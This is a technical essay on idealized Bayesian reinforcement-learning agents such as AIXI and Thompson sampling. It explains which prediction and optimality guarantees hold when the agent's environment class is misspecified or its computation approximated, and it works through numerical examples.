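# Misspecification and approximation in idealized Bayesian agents: which guarantees and safety claims survive

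## What do idealized Bayesian agents promise, and on what assumptions?

An idealized Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker. It assigns a probability to each world it might be in, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study how an agent would learn and act without limits on computation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) recommends treating AIXI as an abstract description of strong AI rather than a method for building it.

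Researchers have proved many results about how well such agents predict and act. Most of the proofs assume realizability, which means that the agent's list of possible worlds, called the environment class M, includes the world it inhabits. When that world includes other agents, this assumption is usually called a "grain of truth". A class that lacks the true world is misspecified.

### Agent, environment and value

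At each discrete time step t, the agent emits an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions would be motor commands, the observations camera data, and the reward a number from a human supervisor or an automatic check. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps any history to probabilities for the next action. An environment ν maps any history and action to probabilities for the next percept, and μ is the true environment.

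This setting drops most of the simplifying assumptions of ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. The next percept may depend on the entire history, the agent may see only part of what matters, and some actions may lead into traps it cannot escape. Leike acknowledges one remaining simplification, which is that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. This is less accurate for a robot whose processor is part of the world it models than for a chess program.

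An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γₖ, and the discounts sum to a finite number. Write Γₜ for the sum of all discounts from step t onward. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, divided by Γₜ to keep it between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

The expectation is over futures in which h has already happened, π acts and ν responds. Vmax(ν, h) is the highest value that any policy attains. The most common discounting is geometric, where γₖ is the k-th power of a fixed number below 1. If that number is 0.99, the next 459 steps always carry just over 99% of the weight, so the agent's effective horizon never grows.

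### The mixture and AIXI

If the agent knew μ, it would only have to plan. It could look ahead through every branch, averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions in turn. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, finds nothing remarkable in that case; it is standard sequential decision theory. The agent of interest does not know μ and plans with a stand-in, the mixture ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over every ν in M

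Here w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν. The weights are all positive and sum to 1, and M is finite or countably infinite. Once a history h has occurred, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h. Take two candidate worlds with weight ½ each, one where a lever pays out on 90% of pulls and one where it pays out on 50%. A single payout raises the first world's weight from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The rule multiplies, so a world that starts at weight 0 stays there whatever the evidence.

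The value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the members of M, weighted by the current w(ν | h). A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes this average, so it explores only when the expected gain from exploring outweighs the expected loss of reward.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a particular class M and prior weights w. M contains every computable environment and also includes environments that may stop producing percepts. The weight of ν is proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so simpler environments start with more weight. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine (roughly, the programming language), so AIXI is a family of agents rather than a single agent.

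Hutter presents AIXI as assuming only that some computable distribution generates the world. Leike calls this a weak assumption and points out that current physical theories are computable. That seems fair for inanimate physics, but much less so for a world that contains another AIXI. AIXI is not computable, so its class of computable environments excludes such a world.

### Why realizability does the work

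Every term in the sum that defines ξ is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. If μ is in M, then for every history

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) × μ(h)

The name for this property is dominance. It is almost embarrassingly simple, and the learning results for ξ all descend from it.

To state its consequences, we need two measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over data drawn from P, of ln(P/Q). If a forecaster's loss is −ln q when an outcome it gave probability q occurs, the KL divergence is the expected extra loss, in nats, from using Q instead of P when P is true. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

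Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and a forecaster assigns heads a probability of 1/3. For a single toss, the total variation distance is 1/3 and the KL divergence is about 0.23 nats. Over an infinite sequence of tosses, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, because the event "heads make up at most half of the tosses in the long run" has probability 0 under the coin's true distribution and 1 under the forecaster's. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

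Dominance bounds the KL divergence between μ and ξ, which is the average of ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) under μ. The ratio μ(h)/ξ(h) never exceeds 1/w(μ), so the divergence never exceeds ln(1/w(μ)), however long the history. If the true world has a prior weight of 2^−100, the total divergence over the agent's whole existence is at most 100 × ln 2, or a little over 69 nats. Averaged over a million steps, that is at most about 0.00007 nats a step. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected number of steps at which the one-step forecast is off by more than 0.1 in total variation is below 3,500, even over an infinite history.

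If the true world is deterministic, the agent can guess its next percept wrong at most 100 times. Each time the percept it considers most probable turns out wrong, the actual percept had probability at most ½ under the mixture, so the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) falls by at least half. The ratio starts at 1 and cannot fall below 2^−100.

These results bound a total but don't bound how quickly predictions converge. For Solomonoff's mixture, which predicts without acting and which AIXI's mixture extends to agents that act, Leike notes that the probability of the correct next symbol in a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function that converges to 1.

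Dominance also implies a stronger kind of convergence, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which follows from dominance and means that any event the forecaster gives probability 0 also has true probability 0. Under this condition, with true probability 1, the forecaster's beliefs about the entire infinite future merge with the truth, in the sense that the total variation distance between them goes to zero as the history grows.

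The guarantee covers the entire future, which Leike illustrates with ravens. If all ravens are black, a forecaster that dominates the truth becomes nearly certain that every raven is black, although it has seen only finitely many. The theorem's assumption is also close to necessary, so we shouldn't expect the full result without it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that, given a mild side condition, a forecaster whose beliefs merge in this strong sense must satisfy absolute continuity.

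Merging applies only to the history that the agent's own policy produces in μ, which is a serious limit for agents. If two environments make the same predictions about the results of the agent's actions and differ only on what would happen if it acted otherwise, the ratio of their weights never changes. The agent's forecasts can therefore become perfect while the prior alone still determines the relative weight it gives to their predictions about actions it doesn't take.

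### From predicting to acting

Rewards are part of the percepts, so good forecasts give good estimates of reward. A policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures it produces in them. Combined with merging, this bound implies on-policy value convergence. If an agent follows any policy π in any environment μ in M, the gap between its estimate of π's value, V(π, ξ, h), and the true value, V(π, μ, h), goes to zero with probability 1.

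Despite the word "value", this guarantee is about prediction, and it holds for every policy, however bad. As Leike stresses, another policy may be worth far more in the true environment, and an agent that underrates that policy may never try it and so never learn its true value.

Guarantees about action need a different argument. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves two. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no policy does at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one in every environment in M and strictly better in some. This holds because such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than the Bayes-optimal policy, which already has the highest possible.

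There is also a quantitative version. If a rival policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one only in environment λ, its gain in any other environment η is at most that loss times w(λ)/w(η). When λ has ten times the weight of η, a loss of 0.01 in λ allows a gain of at most 0.1 in η. When the weight ratio is 100 or more, the same loss gives a bound of at least 1, the maximum possible value, so the bound no longer rules out any gain.

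The proof of Pareto optimality does not assume that μ is in M. The theorem therefore still holds under misspecification, but only because it compares policies across the environments in M and guarantees nothing about performance outside M. It is weak even under realizability, since Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when M contains all computable environments.

Hutter's second result, self-optimization, is the more substantial one. Suppose there is some policy, however contrived, whose value approaches the best possible value in every environment in M. Then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible value in μ as well. Call the amount by which a policy falls below the optimum its shortfall, and let Δ be the contrived policy's average shortfall over M, weighted by w. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is at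 most Δ. Its shortfall in μ, multiplied by w(μ), is one non-negative term of that average. Hence

shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ Δ / w(μ)

As Δ goes to zero, so does the right-hand side. (With discounting, current weights replace prior ones, and Hutter shows that the current weight of μ almost surely stays above some positive number.)

A small prior weight weakens this bound far more than it weakens the bound for prediction. A weight of 2^−100 contributes only its negative logarithm, 69 nats, to the prediction bound, but it multiplies this one by 2^100, about 10^30. Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the inequality is uninformative until Δ drops below 10^−30. The limit is the same, but over any finite period this proof gives an actor a much weaker guarantee from realizability than a forecaster gets.

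The result also depends on whether such a contrived policy exists for M. One exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the last observation and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. An agent with a lifetime of m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimate the transition probabilities, and then act on the estimate. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount of order m^(−1/3).

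The discounted version also requires the effective horizon to grow without bound, as it does when γₖ = 1/k². Geometric discounting, the usual choice in practice, does not meet this condition. For many other classes of environments, no policy gets near the best average reward in every member. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to permanently high reward and the right door to permanently low reward, and that in a second world the doors are swapped. No policy gets near the best average reward in both. The class of all computable environments contains both worlds, so Hutter's theorem on average reward does not apply to AIXI.

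### Three ways to break the assumptions

The simplest misspecification is an environment class M that omits the true environment μ. Then w(μ) is 0, dominance reduces to ξ(h) ≥ 0, and the bound ln(1/w(μ)) becomes infinite. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight from zero. The agent may still predict well if some member of M is close enough to μ, but the dominance argument no longer proves that it will.

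A second fault concerns designs that must predict a policy. The results above did not require predicting the agent's policy π, because π contributes the same factor to the probability of a history under μ and under ξ, and the factor cancels from the ratio. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, replaces long-range planning with predictions of its own future actions. Some safety proposals have an agent predict a mentor, which is a trusted human or policy that the agent can let choose actions in its place. An agent in an environment with other agents has to predict them too.

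In each case the agent needs a policy class P and a mixture ζ over its members. If the true policy π is in P, the same algebra shows that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it. This condition is hard to meet when agents model one another, because the other agents' policies may themselves be Bayes-optimal for some class, so P has to contain the best policies for beliefs about P. According to Leike, earlier work had met it only for small classes. His own construction achieves it for a large class by using reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

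The remaining fault is approximation, in inference or in planning. Even if M contains μ and P contains the right policy, the agent may compute only an approximation of ξ, or choose an action that is good but not optimal under ξ. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts, exact lookahead over 20 steps has 10^40 branches. Some of these errors can be bounded. Cutting the lookahead off at step m changes any value by at most Γₘ/Γₜ, so an agent with the 0.99 discount that plans only 459 steps ahead misjudges a policy's value by at most 0.01.

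Some approximations introduce more than small arithmetic errors. A program that saves time by discarding every environment below some threshold weight may discard the true environment, μ, and so give it weight zero.

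## What already fails when the true environment is in the class?

A Bayes-optimal agent can act badly forever even when its class M contains the true environment μ and the agent computes every quantity exactly. We need to identify these failures first so that we don't attribute them to misspecification.

### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter once conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and his result covers any Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents trade off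 exploration against reward in a principled way.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a small example. An agent has two buttons. The safe button always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent assigns probability ½ to the world where the second button always gives 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible starting step i. Its discount factor is 0.9.

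At step 0 there is a ¼ chance that the second button already pays. If it doesn't, one wasted press lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.45. Trying it once is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, that rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves the "never pays" world with weight 102/103. Another try is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the safe button. Pressing the safe button gives no evidence about the second one, so the agent never tries the second one again.

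Suppose the true starting step is 1,000. That world began with a positive weight of about 5 in ten million, and nothing the agent observes ever contradicts it. From step 1,000 on, the agent collects ½ per step when it could collect 1, even though its forecasts of its own rewards are always exactly right.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for learning to act. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every μ in M,

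Vmax(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

along the histories that π itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. The weak standard tolerates infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's life. The button-pressing agent fails both, with a shortfall of ½ at every step from 1,000 onward.

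They then asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, meets these standards in the class of deterministic computable environments. They found that no agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some time T give up long runs of "down", where "long" means covering a quarter of the discounted future (29 steps with a discount of 0.99). A second environment is identical except that a long run of "down" after T unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers this reward and gets at most ½ when at least ¾ is available.

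The argument needs a definite time T, so it covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomizes can let its chance of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent, Inq. Its chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, and it is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

The weak standard is achievable under geometric discounting too. Lattimore and Hutter's agent picks the first environment on a fixed list that is consistent with the history so far, and follows the best policy for that environment. At step k, with probability 1/k, it begins a burst of random actions lasting log k steps. Over a million steps, it makes about 14 bursts on average, none longer than 15 steps (taking natural logarithms). The bursts must keep getting longer because a short burst cannot find a reward that takes a long sequence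 of actions to reach.

This result has two limits. First, no deterministic computable policy can be even weakly optimal, since for any such policy some computable environment gives reward 1 for every action the policy would not take and 0 otherwise. Second, if the discount is γₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), no weakly optimal policy exists, computable or not. Under that discount, half the weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so an agent has to explore for about as long as it has already run to learn what matters to it, and doing so repeatedly uses up a fixed share of its lifetime. This discount is nearly the same as 1/k², which satisfies the conditions of Hutter's self-optimization theorem; a growing horizon helps in a class where mistakes are recoverable, but it hurts in the class of all computable environments.

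### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's result leaves open how badly a Bayesian agent can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the answer is almost as badly as anyone likes. Pick any computable policy π, such as a robot's habit of walking in circles. Let ν be an environment that responds exactly as the mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and that pays zero forever after the first deviation. This ν already belongs to AIXI's class, so a change of prior is enough to raise its weight. Their new mixture is

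ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights sum to less than 1, which the construction allows.) Every world in M keeps a positive weight through the ξ term, so nothing is misspecified.

Suppose the agent expects π to earn 0.4. Rewards never exceed 1, so if the agent gives probability p to deviating leading to ruin, deviating is worth at most 1 − p. Once p is above 0.6, deviating is worth less than 0.4 and the agent stays with π. Setting ε to 0.4 in the formula gives ν a weight of ½/(½ + 0.2), or about 0.71, so deviating is worth no more than 0.29.

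That 0.71 stays constant while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ differ only in what happens if the agent deviates from π. The agent is certain to keep following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε, so a smaller ε makes it keep following a worse π.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, an agent that is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right scores an average of 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. Such an agent can also play the same slot machine forever, as long as that machine's average payout is positive, even if others are better. Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward isn't influenced by the prospect of later ruin. And in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with an unbounded effective horizon, Hutter's self-optimization theorem still guarantees good behavior.

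The dogmatic prior barely worsens the agent's predictions, even though the choice of prior can determine nearly everything the agent does. ξ′ gives every history at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, so with ε at 0.4, the bound on total prediction error over the agent's entire existence rises by at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

Probably nobody would choose such a prior on purpose. But AIXI's prior comes from its universal Turing machine, and describing a dogmatic machine on an ordinary one takes only about as many bits as specifying π, ε and the ordinary machine itself. Leike and Hutter propose treating dogmatic machines as unnatural. They also considered requiring short translations to and from some reference machine, but found that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their theorem shows that realizability doesn't rule out a foolish AIXI, but not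 that a typical AIXI is foolish.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which undermines it. Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This score is V(π, ξ) before any history, and AIXI maximizes it by definition if the agent and the measure use the same machine. If they use different machines, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The measure's machine can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

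Balanced Pareto optimality also depends on the machine, because it means having the highest such score. Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but every policy π has it, because wherever another policy first departs from π, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after π's choice and 0 forever after any other. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the machine. In prediction, by contrast, changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant.

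### Repairing exploration with Thompson sampling

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Thompson sampling is a simple way to do this. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights w(ν | h), follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every μ in a countable class M. The chance of falling short of the optimum by more than any fixed amount also goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

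The proof shows how the on-policy guarantee helps the agent choose actions. If μ is in M, its weight almost surely stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps drawing μ and following the policy that is best in μ. More generally, it has a non-negligible chance of adopting the best policy of any environment that retains weight. To forecast accurately along its own behavior, the agent must therefore forecast accurately under all those policies, so it detects any environment that wrongly predicts a better one. Under the dogmatic prior above, about 29% of the early draws would be of environments other than ν, and the agent would soon deviate from π.

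It deviates without weighing the 71% chance of ruin, and this can lead to losses. Leike and colleagues give a mild example with n + 1 slot machines. The agent knows which machine pays 1 − ε, and knows that exactly one of the others pays 1 while the rest pay 0. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the known machine and loses ε per step. Thompson sampling searches for the machine that pays 1 and tries about n/2 of the others on average. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the losses over 1,000 steps are about 1 for the Bayes-optimal agent and 500 for Thompson sampling.

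### Why asymptotically optimal agents enter traps

Unlike slot machines, some environments contain traps that can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous in such environments. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in such an environment, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there is never again a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

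If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. That loss wouldn't matter for a chess program, but a person or an autopilot unable to do anything fatal couldn't do much at all.

The proof resembles the up/down argument. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only n − 1 times, although the situation that permits it keeps recurring. There is a computable world that matches the true one until the n-th try and gives reward 1 forever afterwards. The agent never makes the n-th try, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world it passes up the maximum reward infinitely often, so it is not strongly optimal. This holds for every n, so a strongly optimal agent must keep trying forever. If each try carries at least a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving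 459 of them is below 1%.

Suppose a child wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thinks it unlikely and doesn't test it, though he worries that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, even if it also thought flying was unlikely.

The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since the opportunity must recur in a positive fraction of steps. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although the 2016 proof left this open. But they also state that it tries everything, in the sense required for their argument, whether or not a heaven exists. Leike and colleagues had taken much the same view, writing that such an agent must explore all the traps "because they might contain hidden treasure".

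These failures don't count against an agent's asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, because in an inescapable trap every policy is equally bad. Regret does include the loss, because it compares total reward with what the best policy would have collected from the beginning. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero, but only if the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent which switches to the best policy late can still regain most of the value. With geometric discounting this is a very strong condition. The horizon stays fixed, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on.

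Making M as large as possible to avoid misspecification can make exploration more dangerous. The theorem depends on the agent's refusal to rule out any computable environment. Each environment added to M to make sure that μ is included may also be one where an apparent trap leads to high reward, and an agent that must be optimal in all of them has to test it. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's decision to stop exploring as reasonable, and their own proposal leaves exploration to a mentor. But AIXI declines to jump off a cliff by the same calculation that keeps a dogmatic agent walking in circles. Whether that calculation is prudent depends on whether the prior's predictions of danger are justified, and an agent can't find this out if it always avoids the predicted danger.

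A Bayes-optimal agent in a general environment has no guarantee of acting well, even when M contains μ. Misspecification can still make its predictions along its own path inaccurate. Thompson sampling does have a guarantee of acting well, but the proof requires the weight of μ to stay above zero, and that weight is zero from the start when M omits μ.

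## What does a Bayesian predictor learn when the truth is outside its class?

When M omits the true environment μ, the mixture ξ still predicts almost as well as the best member of M, but that member may predict poorly.

### The bound that survives

Dominance holds for every member of M, not only for the true environment. For any ρ in M and any history h, ξ(h) is at least w(ρ) × ρ(h), however badly ρ describes the world. We can therefore use any ρ as a stepping stone between μ and ξ:

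ln(μ(h)/ξ(h)) = ln(μ(h)/ρ(h)) + ln(ρ(h)/ξ(h))

The last term never exceeds ln(1/w(ρ)). Averaging under μ turns the other two logarithms into KL divergences. Write Dₙ(μ, ρ) for the KL divergence from μ to ρ over the first n percepts. The inequality holds for every ρ, so it holds for the best one:

Dₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ min over ρ in M of [ln(1/w(ρ)) + Dₙ(μ, ρ)]

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) derive this inequality in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* while proving a bound on the squared error of ξ's forecasts. If μ is in M, choosing ρ = μ makes the second term zero and recovers the constant ln(1/w(μ)). If μ is not in M, the second term can grow without limit.

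How fast Dₙ grows determines how much of the guarantee remains. Suppose μ matches ρ except at one step, where μ makes some percept certain and ρ gives it a probability of 0.01. This adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to Dₙ once. The total loss is still finite, so ξ's one-step forecasts still converge to the truth. As Veness and colleagues note, the forecasts also converge on average over time if Dₙ grows more slowly than n. If Dₙ grows in proportion to n, the bound doesn't rule out the same error at every step forever.

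The best ρ can be different for each n, so a mixture can learn to predict a world that no member matches. For example, the class might contain only coins whose heads rates have finitely many binary digits, while the true coin's rate has infinitely many. Every member's loss then grows in proportion to n. But if the mixture uses a rate with k digits, its loss is about k × ln 2 nats from the prior weight, plus a little for specifying k and on the order of n/4^k nats from rounding error. Ten digits are enough for a million tosses, with a total loss of roughly a dozen nats. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) makes the general point that a Bayesian mixture can predict well far beyond the set on which its prior concentrates.

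### Where belief settles

The bound limits the total loss but doesn't determine which hypotheses gain weight. Berk showed in 1966 that, for independent data and under rather strong restrictions on the hypotheses, belief concentrates on those closest to the truth in KL divergence, according to the summary in Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009). Each observation adds ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) to the log odds of ρ₁ against ρ₂, and by the law of large numbers the average addition converges to the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. The odds in favor of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially.

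Suppose a coin has a true heads rate of 0.7, and the class contains only the rates 0.5 and 0.9, with equal prior weights. Both rates are off by 0.2, but the divergence from the truth is about 0.082 nats per toss for 0.5 and 0.154 for 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5 by 5/9, and each tail multiplies them by 5. After 100 tosses with the expected 70 heads, the odds in favor of 0.5 are about 1,260 to 1. However, there is about a 22% chance of 74 or more heads, which would put 0.9 ahead. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that 0.9 is ahead is about 1%.

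Before the first toss, the agent's forecast is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7, the true probability of heads. Learning then lowers the forecast to 0.5. The agent now refuses a bet that costs 0.6 and pays 1 on heads, although its true expected value is +0.1. It accepts a bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 on tails, expecting to gain 0.1, and loses 0.1 on average each time. On-policy value convergence, which realizability guarantees for every policy, fails here even with unlimited data.

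The class member closest to the truth in KL divergence isn't always the most useful one for a decision. An agent convinced that the heads rate was 0.9 would have accepted the first bet. In a more extreme case, a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the class contains only "always heads" and "fair coin". The first tails reduces the weight of "always heads" to zero, and from then on the agent expects heads half the time.

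Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this sensitivity to the logarithmic loss, which becomes infinite when a model gives probability 0 to something that happens. He also reviews how misspecification affects a Bayesian's stated uncertainty. If a model assumes that measurement noise has variance 1 when the true variance is 4, its 95% intervals for the mean will contain the true mean only about 67% of the time, however many measurements the agent takes. More data usually reduces the influence of a poor prior, but Jewson notes that it generally doesn't fix a misspecified model.

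### When belief never settles

The agent's beliefs may never settle on one hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and a class that contains only the heads rates 0.2 and 0.8. Both rates are equally far from the truth. Each heads multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 4, and each tails divides them by 4. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 32% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100, in which case the agent favors one rate by at least 2^200 to 1. Over an infinite sequence of tosses, the favored rate changes infinitely often.

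Adding every heads rate between 0 and 1 to the class solves that problem, but an agent that assumes independent tosses still can't learn patterns in their order. With a uniform prior over heads rates, it forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast converges to ½, which is the best that any member of the class can do.

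Now suppose the sequence is one heads, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. After ten blocks, the agent has seen 341 heads in 1,023 tosses and forecasts heads with probability 0.334. Its belief about the heads rate has a standard deviation of about 0.015. The next 1,024 tosses all land heads and raise the forecast to 0.667, a change of more than 20 times that standard deviation, and the 2,048 tails that follow bring it back down. The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and for roughly the first third of each block it gives the higher probability to the wrong outcome.

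Berk's theorem does not apply here because the tosses aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. The proportion of heads does not converge, so the closest member of the class keeps changing. AIXI would learn this sequence because a short program generates it. But Ryabko (2010) points out in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* that every predictor has some sequence on which it does no better than uniform guessing. In one such sequence, each outcome is the one the predictor considers least likely.

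Shalizi's paper gives sufficient conditions for belief to settle when the data are dependent and every hypothesis is wrong. The main condition is that each hypothesis's average log loss per step, relative to the truth, converges to a limit. The doubling blocks violate this condition. The prior must also give very little weight to hypotheses whose averages converge slowly. For example, the hypothesis that the whole record so far will repeat forever fits that record perfectly and soon fails, but by then a new version fits the longer record. If such hypotheses have too much prior weight, one of them always has the most posterior weight.

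Under these and some more technical conditions, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest loss rate, h*. The total variation distance between the agent's next-step forecast and the true probabilities is eventually at most about 2√h*, which is 0.2 when h* = 0.01 nats. The bound can be loose. For the coin with a true rate of 0.7, it is 0.57, while the actual error is 0.2.

A designer can't check all these conditions by looking at the prior, because the limit on how much weight it can give to slowly converging hypotheses depends on the unknown process and on how wrong the best hypothesis is. Shalizi concludes that conditions on the prior alone don't seem to be enough to guarantee convergence, at least with his methods.

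His main example is more encouraging. A process emits even-length runs of 1s separated by runs of 0s of any length. The class contains every model that predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones and never gives any symbol probability 0. No such model is right, because a long enough run of 1s fills its memory and hides whether the run's length so far is odd or even. But models with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so h* is zero. The agent's belief keeps moving to models with longer memories, and its next-step forecasts converge to the truth. However, it always gives a positive probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which can never happen.

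### How belief can miss the best member

Berk's theorem might suggest that a Bayesian with independent data will find the best model in its class, but in an ordinary regression problem constructed by Grünwald and van Ommen, this takes far longer than one would expect. The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 input variables. In each model, Y is a weighted sum of the first p inputs plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The prior covers every p from 0 to 50, with standard priors on the weights and the variance.

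The data violate only the assumption of constant variance. Each data point independently has a 50% chance that all its inputs and Y are exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs are random and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. The class contains a very good approximation, with p = 4, the correct weights and a noise variance of 1/40. It is the closest member to the truth in KL divergence, has the lowest squared error and correctly predicts the size of its own errors.

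Standard Bayesian inference instead put most of its weight on models with too many inputs. Over roughly the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best member, and it overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but much more slowly when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs rather than 50. In control runs where the model was correct, Bayesian inference did very well, and the extra inputs made almost no difference.

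The results suggest that with unlimited inputs the agent would never recover, but they don't prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that this kind of failure is permanent in a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause trouble and that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave this way. Several non-Bayesian methods of model selection, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data.

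These results are consistent with the surviving bound, since the mixture's log loss stayed low throughout the experiments. If a single member of the class has near-minimal log loss, its squared error is also near-minimal, but this need not hold for a mixture, which can behave unlike any of its members. Here, uncertainty about the weights of many inputs probably helps the mixture's log loss, because it adds variance to the forecast where the inputs are large and none where they are zero, which roughly imitates the true noise. The same uncertainty makes the estimate of the average Y worse. This matters for agents like AIXI, which choose actions by their estimated average reward, because a low log loss relative to the class doesn't ensure that those estimates are accurate.

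The problem can't arise if the class already contains every mixture of its members. For regression, that would mean allowing noise with the shape of any mixture of Gaussians, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. They propose slowing down the updates instead, by raising each likelihood to a power η called the learning rate:

new weight of ν ∝ w(ν) × ν(h)^η

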